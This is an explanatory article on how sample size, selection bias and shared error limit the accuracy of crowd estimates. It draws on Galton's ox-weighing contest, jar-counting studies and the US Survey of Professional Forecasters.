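# Asking only part of a crowd: sample size, bias and the accuracy of collective estimates

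## What changes when only part of a crowd is asked?

The wisdom of crowds is the finding that when many people answer the same factual question, their average or majority answer is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Forecasting groups, expert panels and juries rely on some version of this, but hardly any can ask everybody, so they combine the answers of some people and treat the result as the whole group's. That result can be wrong because of who happened to answer or because the whole group was mistaken to begin with, and correcting one kind of error does little to correct the other.

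### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and analysed them in *Vox Populi* (1907), discarding 13 as defective or illegible. He reported that the median of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 lb and that the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1 per cent.

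Both figures are slightly off. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets and found that the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses was 1,208 lb, and that the organiser's letter gave the ox's weight as 1,197 lb. The median was therefore 11 lb too high. Galton seems to have noticed a slip in his draft and then altered the wrong number. He had left the mean out of his article, but after a reader estimated it from the published table, Galton (1907) gave the exact figure in a letter to *Nature*. It was 1,197 lb, the same as the corrected weight.

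Later accounts mix these numbers. According to Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, James Surowiecki's popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds* gave the mean as the crowd's answer, though Galton had argued for the median, and several authors repeated the change. Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) still uses 1,207 and 1,198.

The individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter of them were below 1,162 lb and a quarter above 1,236 lb. Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, calculated a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far answers scatter around their mean) of 61.9 lb. Only one entrant guessed the correct weight, 1,197 lb, while 352 guessed too low and 434 too high. The low guesses were further off on average, which pulled the mean below the median and to the correct weight. This was partly luck, since another 787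 similar visitors would probably have produced a mean a couple of pounds away. Nobody could have known beforehand that the mean would be more accurate than the median for this ox.

### Splitting the error

The crowd is the N people whose answers an organiser could have collected, and the subset is the k people the organiser actually asks. An aggregate is a single answer that stands for many, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. The choice of aggregate matters because a few absurd entries can badly distort a mean. Dietrich and List point out that guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed Galton's median. Galton also had a democratic reason for preferring the median, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

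The crowd centre is the mean, median or other aggregate of the estimates that every member of the crowd would give. If the crowd is the 787 entrants, its centre is 1,197 lb using the mean and 1,208 lb using the median.

Mean squared error measures accuracy as the average squared distance between an answer and the truth. Squaring keeps a miss of +10 from cancelling a miss of −10, and it makes one big miss count for more than several small ones. For a single card drawn from Galton's box, the mean squared error is about 3,830. Taking the square root converts this back to pounds and gives a typical miss of 62 lb.

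When the answer is a probability, the same measure is called the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is better than the average of their two scores (0.085). Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes. The original formula, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Published scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same version.

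With these terms the error of a subset comes apart into two gaps:

subset's aggregate − truth = (subset's aggregate − crowd centre) + (crowd centre − truth)

The crowd centre is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the identity holds for any numerical question and any aggregate. The identity separates two problems. One is the crowd bias, which is the gap between the crowd centre and the truth. Asking more members of the same crowd cannot remove this bias, because even asking all of them would give only the crowd centre.

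The gap between the subset and the crowd centre needs one more cut. Imagine that the organiser recruits a subset in the same way over and over, and writes down the aggregate each time. The aggregates will scatter, because different people turn up. That scatter is sampling error, and over many repetitions it averages out to zero. The aggregates may also scatter around a point that is not the crowd centre, because this way of recruiting favours people who answer differently from the rest. The distance from that point to the crowd centre is selection bias. So:

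error = sampling error + selection bias + crowd bias

and, averaged over the repetitions,

mean squared error = average squared sampling error + (selection bias + crowd bias)²

Sampling error always adds to the total. The two biases add together before the squaring, so they can cancel: a lopsided subset of a mistaken crowd may come out nearer the truth than the crowd itself. If the subset is a random draw and the aggregate is a mean, selection bias is exactly zero, and what remains is the squared crowd bias plus a term for chance. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) needed the same result for batches of cells and contains a proof. The chance term there shrinks as the subset grows and vanishes when the subset is the entire group. (For a median, the selection bias of a random draw is usually small but need not be zero.)

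An organiser who has only the subset's answers can roughly estimate the sampling error from how much those answers vary, but can't detect either bias from them.

### A tight cluster in the wrong place

Suppose two crowds of five people guess the age of a 90-year-old tree. Everyone in the first crowd learned the same faulty rule of thumb, while the members of the second have nothing in common.

| | Shared rule | Nothing in common |
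|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 60, 75, 90, 105, 120 |
| Crowd centre (mean) | 70 | 90 |
| Crowd bias | −20 | 0 |
| Mean squared error, one person | 402 | 450 |
| Mean squared error, random pair | 400.75 | 168.75 |
| Squared error, all five | 400 | 0 |

Someone who can ask only one person is slightly better off asking the crowd with the shared rule, but someone who can ask two is better off asking the other crowd. All ten possible pairs from the shared-rule crowd miss by at least 18.5 years, while eight of the ten pairs from the other crowd miss by 15 years or less. Yet an organiser who did not know the tree's age would be reassured by two answers of 69 and 71, and worried by answers of 60 and 105.

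Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* summarises a study in which Jack Soll of Duke University and two colleagues asked participants to imagine owning a retail company and gave each of them four consultants to help predict its value a year later. Participants who saw only the consultants' backgrounds preferred a mixed group. Those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants whose answers were similar, which tends to mean consultants with the same background. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds a related result in a mathematical model of grant panels and hiring committees. If the members trained alike and so make similar errors, enlarging the panel makes its verdicts steadier but hardly more accurate, because averaging removes the momentary noise in each judgment and leaves nearly all of the shared bias.

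More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd's mean more accurate. The diversity prediction theorem, an identity popularized by the economist Scott Page, states that the squared error of a crowd's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. For the tree, that is 402 − 2 = 400 in one crowd and 450 − 450 = 0 in the other. But spreading the guesses out usually increases the individual errors as well as the variance. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined a long-running American survey of professional economic forecasters and found that the more the forecasters disagreed, the further off their mean tended to be, presumably because hard questions produce both effects.

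Their data also weaken the general claim somewhat. In nearly 10,000 forecasts, the mean beat every forecaster less than 2% of the time and most of them less than 70% of the time. In one case, about 85% of the individuals did better than the mean. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the squared error of the mean is no larger than the average squared error of the members. A few wild forecasts can make that average very large.

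Crowd bias can be much larger than it was in Plymouth. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) compares three estimation tasks. Crowds were very accurate when judging a strip of paper, but far off when guessing the number of candies in a jar or pages in a book. The paper concludes that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, because people retell the successes. Three tasks can't support so broad a conclusion, but it is a fair warning about anecdotes, including Galton's ox, the most retold of them.

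### How people end up in the subset

Which error dominates depends largely on how the subset was chosen. A random draw, in which every member of the crowd has the same chance of selection, removes selection bias but leaves chance error. The mean of ten cards drawn at random from Galton's box would typically be about 20 lb away from the mean of all 787. Galton's correspondent, a Mr Hooker, got closer with ten numbers by averaging the guesses at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile in the published table. His result was 1,196 lb, one pound below the full mean. Galton remarked that a small orderly sample is as useful for this purpose as a much larger random one, but putting the sample in order had required all 787 cards. A random draw also reproduces the crowd's own error. In the crowd with the faulty rule about trees, for example, the average of any pair also leaves out the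 20 years.

More often people select themselves, by choosing to answer a poll or paying sixpence to enter a competition. Those who take part may differ from those who don't, and a larger turnout of the same kind of people doesn't reduce the difference. Its size is usually unknown, because nobody has the missing answers. The argument over this began within weeks of Galton's article, when F. H. Perry-Coste wrote to *Nature* to object that most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and that Galton had measured a *vox expertorum* (voice of experts) rather than a *vox populi* (voice of the people). Galton replied that there were too many entrants for most to be experts, and that some of the guesses were too wild. He admitted that he had no facts to test this with, and suggested that future cards include a line for "Occupation". The dispute is about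 which crowd the 787 cards represent. Their mean has no selection bias if the crowd is the entrants themselves, but the bias may be large if the crowd is the fairgoers, or the voters to whom Galton compared the entrants, and it can't be measured from the cards alone.

A modern repeat had the same gap in its evidence. The American broadcaster NPR asked its audience to guess a cow's weight from pictures, and *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015) reported a mean guess of 1,287 lb against a true weight of 1,355 lb. With that many guesses, chance can explain very little of the 68 lb error. The rest is some mixture of selection bias and crowd bias, which the poll gives no way to separate. The guesses clustered at 850 to 950 lb and at 1,250 to 1,350 lb. If one group centres on 900 lb and the other on 1,300 lb, moving a tenth of all respondents from one group to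 the other shifts the mean by 40 lb, so it matters quite a lot who chose to answer.

The remaining method is to choose people for their skill. Researchers call a small group chosen this way, with its answers averaged, a select crowd. The organiser wants its average to differ from the crowd centre, and hopes that the difference is in the direction of the truth. This can fail if the organiser relies on a poor sign of skill. NPR asked its respondents whether they had ever worked with cows, and the average guess of the self-described experts was off by 83 lb, slightly worse than the average of all respondents. Good judges may also be hard to spot. Perry-Coste knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already among the best judges of weight in his district, but an organiser going by age or job title would have passed him over. Even real experts may have learned from the same teachers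 and so share their mistakes, and because a select crowd is small, a single bad answer can change its average a lot.

### What a wise crowd needs

The usual conditions for a wise crowd are that its members know something about the question, answer independently, and err on both sides of the truth. Psychologists call the last of these bracketing, and *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* treats it as central, because independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth, and averaging then cancels them. Galton's entrants bracketed the weight well, with 352 guesses below it and 434 above. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), researchers generally assume that answers are independent and don't lean systematically to one side. The second assumption is a strong one. Reia and Fontanari observe that people whose guesses scatter evenly around the right answer must, in some sense,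 already know it, and they suspect that error cancellation remains a popular explanation partly because it is so hard to check.

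## How far does a random handful stray from the full crowd?

The typical sampling error of a mean depends almost entirely on how widely the crowd's guesses scatter and how many people the organiser asks.

### The square-root rule

Call the standard deviation of the crowd's guesses σ. One person drawn at random misses the crowd centre by some amount, and the average of that miss squared is σ², by definition. Now draw k people, putting each name back in the hat before the next draw so that the draws are unrelated. Squaring the sum of their misses gives k squared terms, each worth σ² on average, plus cross terms (one person's miss times another's) that average zero. The squared sum is therefore kσ² on average. The mean is the sum divided by k, which makes its average squared miss kσ²/k², or σ²/k. Taking the root:

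typical sampling error = σ/√k

Statisticians call this the standard error. Halving it takes four times as many people.

A real organiser doesn't ask the same person twice, and this helps a little. The misses of the whole crowd add up to zero, so if the first person drawn guessed high, the people left in the hat must on average be slightly low. Each cross term then averages −σ²/(N − 1) instead of zero, and there are k(k − 1) of them. Adding them in gives

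typical sampling error = σ/√k × √((N − k)/(N − 1))

The second factor is the finite population correction. It is 1 when the organiser asks one person and 0 when they ask everybody. For a pair drawn from the five tree-guessers with nothing in common, squaring the whole formula gives 450/2 × 3/4 = 168.75, which matches the earlier table.

The example is a fair like Galton's, with 800 entrants whose guesses have a standard deviation of 75 lb. The last column shows a crowd of 8 million with the same standard deviation.

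| People asked | Share of the 800 | Typical sampling error, crowd of 800 | Typical sampling error, crowd of 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 33.5 lb | 33.5 lb |
| 25 | 3% | 14.8 lb | 15.0 lb |
| 100 | 12.5% | 7.0 lb | 7.5 lb |
| 400 | 50% | 2.7 lb | 3.8 lb |
| 800 | 100% | 0 | 2.7 lb |

If the subsets' means follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one typical error of the crowd's centre and 95% fall within two. So about one in twenty groups of five would have a mean more than 67 lb from the centre.

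Making the crowd ten thousand times larger barely changes how far a random subset of a given size is likely to stray from it, unless the subset is a large part of the smaller crowd. A random answer is about as informative when 8 million people remain unasked as when 700 do. *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size* notes that the crowd's size, N, appears only in the correction, which stays close to 1 for small subsets. The correction is 0.95 for 30 people out of 300, and still 0.63 for 180 out of 300.

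Many people find it hard to believe that a random sample's accuracy depends mainly on its size, not on its share of the population. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable sample must include at least 10% of the population, and 16 said this seemed right. The students then drew random samples from imaginary colleges of 400, 1,000 and 10,000 people, each 40% female, and compared results. By the standard error formula, a 10% sample typically misses the true percentage by 7.4 points in the smallest college and 1.5 points in the largest, while a sample of 40 misses by between 7.4 and 7.7 points in all three. Afterwards, 22 of the 30 students rejected the 10% rule outright. Smith also points out that a few thousand coin flips give a good estimate of the chance of heads, although the "population" of possible flips is infinite.

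### Mean, median or geometric mean

The √k rule applies to means. The median uses only the order of the guesses and the value of the middle one or two, so it discards useful information when guesses are bell-shaped. In large subsets, its typical sampling error is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times that of the mean, so the median of 100 guesses is about as steady as the mean of 64. The difference is slightly smaller in tiny groups. For five people at the fair, the median is typically off by about 40 lb, compared with 33 lb for the mean. For two people, the median and mean are the same.

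The median protects a small sample against a single extreme error. Suppose five entrants guess 1,150, 1,180, 1,200, 1,220 and 1,250 lb. The mean and median are both 1,200 lb. If the last entrant mistakenly writes 12,500, the mean jumps to 3,450 lb but the median stays at 1,200. With 800 entrants, the same mistake would raise the mean by only 14 lb.

A random subset of five will include that card only once in 160 draws on average. In the other 159, the five come from cards whose mean is 14 lb below the full crowd's. When the card is drawn, the subset's mean is more than 2,200 lb too high. Over many draws these errors cancel, so there is no selection bias, but an organiser who draws only one subset will probably get a mean that is a bit low.

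Guesses at large quantities are skewed toward high values even when nobody makes a slip, because a guess can be ten times too high but can't fall below zero. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked 812 people to estimate the contents of jars holding between 54 and 27,852 objects. The guesses had a long tail of high values, but their logarithms were roughly bell-shaped, so the guesses were approximately lognormal. If the logarithms of a lognormal distribution have mean μ and standard deviation s, its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + s²/2), which is always higher.

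For a jar of about 22,000 objects, the curves that Kao and colleagues fitted give μ ≈ 9.38 and s ≈ 1.30. The crowd's median would then be about 11,800 and its mean about 27,600. Roughly 74% of single guesses fall below that mean, as do the averages of about two-thirds of random groups of four. Across the jars they tested, the crowd's mean tended to be too high and its median too low, by similar amounts.

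The geometric mean suits this shape better. It is the average of the guesses' logarithms, converted back to an ordinary number (for two guesses, the square root of their product). Since the logarithms are bell-shaped, the √k rule applies to them, and the typical sampling error becomes a multiplying factor, e^(s/√k). For the large jar, this is about 1.9 in either direction with four people and about 1.2 with 64. In a lognormal crowd, the geometric mean has the same centre as the median but varies less from sample to sample. It is vulnerable to very low guesses, and a single guess of zero makes the whole result zero.

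Three contests at a Dutch casino chain show how much the choice of aggregate can matter. Visitors made 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that the arithmetic mean was between 346% and 911% too high, and closer to the truth than only 10–14% of the individual guesses. The geometric mean was 19% and 32% too low in two of the contests and 86% too high in the third. With so many guesses, hardly any of this error comes from sampling. Crowd bias depends on the aggregate because each aggregate has its own crowd centre.

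With very few people, the best aggregate may depend on how close an estimate must be to count as good. In simulated groups of four guessing at the large jar, Kao and colleagues found that the geometric mean was the least likely of eight aggregates to come within 40% of the truth, and the most likely to come within 75%. Its estimates centred about 46% too low, so they were seldom very close, but they were also seldom the enormous overestimates that ruin an arithmetic mean. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the guesses, did almost exactly as well as the ordinary mean in these groups, because a tenth of four is less than one guess and so nothing is dropped.

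The choice between the median and the mean hardly matters when guesses are less skewed. According to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the median of professional economic forecasts beat the mean in 50.4% of cases, and their average relative errors were 19% and 20%.

### What remains as the group grows

A researcher with many answers can test the rule by repeatedly drawing small groups from them. If the groups are random, the average squared error should follow the curve a/k + b, where k is the group size, a is the variance of the guesses and b is the squared crowd bias.

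Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, fitted this curve to groups of up to ten. They showed 63 online participants boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds at a time. Measuring errors as a proportion of the true number, they got a = 0.10 and b = 0.045. A group of ten would therefore have a squared error of 0.055, about four-fifths of it from crowd bias, and would typically miss by 23%. Another 62 people first did 12 practice rounds with feedback. Their curve had a = 0.024 and b = 0.003, so a group of ten would typically miss by about 7%, with chance and bias contributing roughly equally. Asking more people would help the trained crowd a fair amount but the untrained crowd very little.

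Leaving out b can produce silly extrapolations. The Astral Codex Ten post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which about 6,900 readers estimated a distance of 2,486 km. The typical error was 918 km for individuals and 714 km for random pairs. The post then fits a curve that assumes an infinite crowd has no error, and calculates that the combined estimate of all 8 billion people on Earth would be within 50 km of the true distance. Its author concedes that a shared mistake, such as one caused by a distorted map, could leave even an infinite crowd 100 km out.

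The way an organiser asks for a number can also change the sampling error. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, had 1,805 people in Japan estimate numbers of dots or quantities such as the height of Mont Blanc. Some typed a number and others marked a point on one of six scales, with about 130 people using each format. People who typed gave round numbers, such as 300 or 400, for about 60% of the questions, but people using scales rarely did. The researchers then drew groups of 2, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 from each format, 5,000 times per question, and measured how far each group's mean was from the truth.

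Error fell with group size on most questions, but in the fitted curves it fell most slowly for typed answers on 17 of the 20. The level at which the error settled showed no such pattern, with typing best on nine questions and worst on four. So typing mainly increased the sampling error. It could make the crowd bias that remained in large groups better or worse, depending on whether a popular round number was near the answer. On one dot question, pairs of typists did as badly as pairs using the worst scale, but groups of more than 20 typists did better than groups using the best scale.

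Honda and colleagues attribute the slow start to a lack of variety, because typed answers bunched on fewer distinct numbers. The √k rule suggests a simpler cause, which is that the typed guesses were more spread out. They had the largest standard deviation on 18 of the 20 questions, and a sample's mean tends to stray further when guesses lie further from the crowd centre, however many different numbers people use.

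Studies that repeatedly draw groups from the same small pool can make the larger groups look steadier than they would be in practice. If a study draws 50 people without repeats from a pool of 130, the finite population correction implies a typical sampling error about a fifth smaller than 50 fresh recruits would have.

Crowd bias was much larger in *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (Martynov, Garimella and West, 2020), which used 1,682 photographs from an online forum where people post pictures from before and after losing or gaining weight. The researchers collected 45 guesses of weight and height for each picture from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and kept about three-quarters after removing typos and apparent cheating. The uncertainty around the average error became very small after about 30 guesses. Even so, the crowd's mean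 was off by an average of 15.5 kg and 6.3 cm. The median was similar, with average errors of 16.1 kg and 6.2 cm.

Nearly all of this was crowd bias, so a 31st guess from the same workers was of little use. The estimates were on average 13.8 kg too low. Workers' guesses leaned towards a reference value close to their own height and weight, so they underestimated heavy people and overestimated light people, and most of the photographs showed heavy people. The error dropped to 8.8 kg on a selection of photographs that matched the workers' own weights. A little of the error may also come from the forum users, who supplied the true weights themselves.

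The accuracy of majority votes also levels off as groups grow. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) used the answers of 138 British teenagers to a 60-question intelligence test. For each group size, they drew 300 random groups and scored the most common answer to every question as if one person had taken the test. The score rose from about 100 for an individual to about 115 for a group of 14, then changed little in larger groups. In a partial replication with online workers, *Collective intelligence of random small crowds* reports that six people were enough to reach the equivalent of 115. The remaining errors are probably due to crowd bias. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that some hard questions have a popular wrong answer, and adding voters would only make that answer more likely to win.

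### A thousand questions

Each of these studies used only one or two kinds of task. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 domains, including country populations, dog breeds, retail prices and film awards. They gathered about 510,000 answers from 1,707 Mechanical Turk workers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. The results show how good the crowd's answer is once more than 100 people have answered, but not how quickly error falls with k, because the researchers did not repeatedly sample small groups.

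On a single question the crowd was only moderately good, ranking on average at the 66th percentile of individual answers on numerical questions and at the 60th on multiple-choice ones. Over the 20 questions of a domain, however, it ranked at about the 86th percentile. Individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was seldom far off. The crowd's gain in rank from a single question to a whole domain was largest where nobody was consistently good. It rose 32 percentile points in estimating retail prices, but only 13 in estimating populations, where some people reliably knew more than others.

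The crowd got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing, and its numerical answers were off by 22% on average. With more than 100 people per question, the median's typical sampling error is about an eighth of the spread among individual guesses, if those guesses follow a bell curve. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably crowd bias, although Simoiu and colleagues did not separate bias from sampling error.

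These figures come from people who answered alone. Other participants saw the three most recent answers, the three most confident ones, or the crowd's consensus so far. Only seeing the consensus made the crowd's ranking significantly worse, by about three percentile points on single questions. On numerical questions, however, the average relative error was lower with the consensus on display (19%) than without it (22%).

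The first three people to answer each question never saw anyone else's answer, so whether they started well was a matter of chance. When their combined answer ranked in the bottom half, the crowd recovered if later participants saw recent or confident answers, but not if they saw the consensus. A hundred independent answers would have diluted the sampling error of the first three, but participants who saw the consensus copied it and spread the error to the whole crowd.

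## Why does each extra person add less?

The square-root rule describes how far a subset's estimate typically is from the crowd's centre. An organiser usually wants to know how far it is from the truth. That distance shrinks more slowly as people are added, because people who answer the same question tend to make some of the same mistakes, and averaging cancels only the part of each person's error that the others don't share.

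### Errors that go together

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two people's errors are related across many questions. It is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always make the same error.

Suppose that each person's error on a question is a constant b plus a part that varies from question to question. The constant is a lean that everyone shares, such as always guessing 5 lb too low. The varying part averages zero over many questions, and its average square is σ². (Both symbols have shifted a little. In the previous section σ was the spread of the crowd's guesses on one question, and b was a squared bias. Here σ describes one person's errors over many questions, and b is the bias itself.)

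Now average k people. Squaring the sum of their varying parts again gives k squared terms and k(k − 1) cross terms. Each squared term is still worth σ² on average, but each cross term is now worth ρσ² instead of zero. Dividing by k² and adding the shared lean gives

mean squared error = b² + (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is the same as

mean squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Only the last term depends on k, and it shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so the mean squared error falls toward b² + ρσ². With σ² = 100, ρ = 0.5 and no lean, the error is 100 for one person, 75 for two, 55 for ten and 50.05 for a thousand. Adding randomly chosen people never makes an average worse in expectation, although it can make a majority vote worse.

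The floor is crowd bias measured over many questions. On any single question, the centre of a large crowd misses by a fixed amount. Part of that miss is the steady lean b, and the rest varies between questions, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with a mean square of ρσ². So a crowd can have no lean over a hundred questions and still be well off on each of them.

Correlated errors could also explain the floor in the curves that Fiechter and Kornell fitted to guesses about boxes of asterisks. If none of that floor came from a steady bias, the correlation between errors was about 0.31 for untrained guessers and about 0.11 for trained ones. Any bias would make the true correlations lower.

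### How many independent people is a group worth?

Leave the lean aside and ask how many independent people, each as accurate as the ones actually asked, would do as well as the group. Their mean squared error would be σ²/n. Setting this equal to (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For any positive ρ this never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people answer.

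| Error correlation ρ | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two people, makes a hundred of them worth nine.

Negative correlation between people's errors would help, since the errors would offset each other, but the average correlation in a large group can't be far below zero. A mean squared error can't be negative, so the average correlation among k people can't fall below −1/(k − 1). That limit is −1 for two people and about −0.03 for 40.

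The effective sample size counts people who are as accurate as the group's members, so a low ρ does not by itself make a group accurate. Suppose everyone in the crowd with σ² = 100 and ρ = 0.5 becomes careless, which adds private noise with a variance of 100 to each estimate. Each person's σ² rises to 200 and ρ falls to 0.25. The ceiling on the effective sample size doubles from 2 to 4, but the floor is still 50, and every small group is less accurate than before.

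Several fields arrived at this formula separately. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. For judgments, researchers usually credit two later works. Robin Hogarth's *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978) asked how many experts a decision maker should consult. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) calculated how many independent sources would match a set of dependent ones, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

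Hogarth worked with correlations instead of squared errors. If an expert's estimates have an average correlation of r with the truth, and two experts' estimates have an average correlation of c with each other, then the mean of k experts has a correlation with the truth of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Broomell and Budescu (2009) point out in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that this is essentially Clemen and Winkler's result, since dividing by r and squaring gives k/(1 + (k − 1)c). In one of their examples, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages from the same five figures. The average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. By the formula, the 13 were worth about 1.6 people, and their mean would correlate with the truth about 1.26 times as strongly as one person's estimates did.

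The formulas have the same form, but c and ρ measure different things. Two forecasters who are always right have a c of 1, but no errors from which to calculate ρ. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. If such a correlation is between the estimates themselves, it partly reflects the experts being right, so it can't simply be used as ρ in the error formula.

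### Why people make the same mistakes

Broomell and Budescu also built a model of where the correlation comes from. Each expert takes a weighted average of some indicators, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds random noise. Let δ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noiseless average. Two experts who weight all the indicators equally have a correlation of 1/(1 + δ), so without noise their estimates would be identical. At the other extreme, where each expert relies on a single indicator and no two use the same one, their correlation is the correlation between the indicators divided by 1 + δ. Experts who never look at the same evidence will therefore still agree if their indicators rise and fall together. The correlation between indicators turned out to be the central factor in the model.

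Forecasting data give some support to the idea that shared evidence matters more than shared method. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of geopolitical events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) covers 6,608 of these forecasters and 497 questions, and adjusts for question difficulty and individual accuracy. Forecasters with the same randomly assigned training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. Teams may not have been assigned at random, however, so teammates may already have thought alike. The training was only a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, so the comparison is a weak test of Arbuzov's worry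 about panels whose members share a professional education.

Forecasters tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so adjusting for difficulty removes much of the overlap in their errors. Without that adjustment, the overlap is large even among skilled forecasters. Three people from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about twenty times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

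Asking the same person again is an extreme case of shared evidence. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compares adding experts with having one expert use several methods as ways to improve an estimate of a correlation. Both have diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helps much more.

### Forty economists

The most thorough measurement of diminishing returns comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which Reia and Fontanari also used. The survey began in 1968 and now has about 40 participants each quarter. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025, revised 2026) examined its forecasts of economic growth and inflation up to mid-2023.

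They wanted the average accuracy across all possible groups of each size. There are over a hundred billion ways to choose 20 people from 40, so they sampled groups at random. For each quarter they drew k forecasters, averaged their errors and squared the result, then averaged over all the quarters. They did this 30,000 times for each group size, averaged the results and divided by the figure for a single forecaster. Then they looked for the values of σ² and ρ that brought the formula closest to the measured curve.

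| Forecast | Estimated ρ | Relative error, 5 forecasters | Relative error, 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, next quarter | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.815 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0.580 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.630 | 0.704 | 0.655 |

The relative errors are mean squared errors, which makes the gains look larger than they would in percentage points. For next-quarter growth, a single forecaster typically missed by 4.3 percentage points (at an annual rate), a group of five by just under 4.0 and a group of 15 by 3.9. For inflation, the figures were 1.9, 1.56 and 1.49 points. By the formula, all 40 economists together are equivalent to 1.24 independent ones on growth and 1.69 on inflation.

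Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the economists disagree. Simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, so growth forecasts tend to be alike, but economists don't agree on how to model inflation. The events of 2020 probably also raised the growth figure, because output collapsed and rebounded and presumably everybody missed badly. Squaring the errors gives such quarters a lot of weight. The calculation also uses raw errors, so it counts any consistent bias in the forecasts as correlation.

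The formula fitted the measured curves almost perfectly, and Diebold and colleagues prove that it had to. Across all groups of a given size, each forecaster appears equally often, and so does each pair. The groups' average squared error therefore depends on only two numbers, the average squared error of individual forecasters and the average product of two forecasters' errors. ρ is the second number divided by the first. The proof doesn't require all pairs to be equally correlated, and in this survey they were not. Among ten economists who answered in every quarter from 2010 to 2019, every pair was within 10% of the typical pair on growth, but many were not on inflation.

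Their conclusion that five to ten forecasters capture most of the benefit is correct, but it follows from how averaging works and isn't specific to economists. Averaging can remove at most (1 − ρ)σ² of the squared error, and k people remove a share 1 − 1/k of that, whatever ρ is. Five people therefore always get 80% of the possible reduction, and ten always get 90%. How much the remaining reduction matters depends on the crowd. If errors were independent, going from five people to 20 would cut the squared error by three-quarters and halve the typical miss. For economists predicting growth, the same step cuts the squared error by less than 4%.

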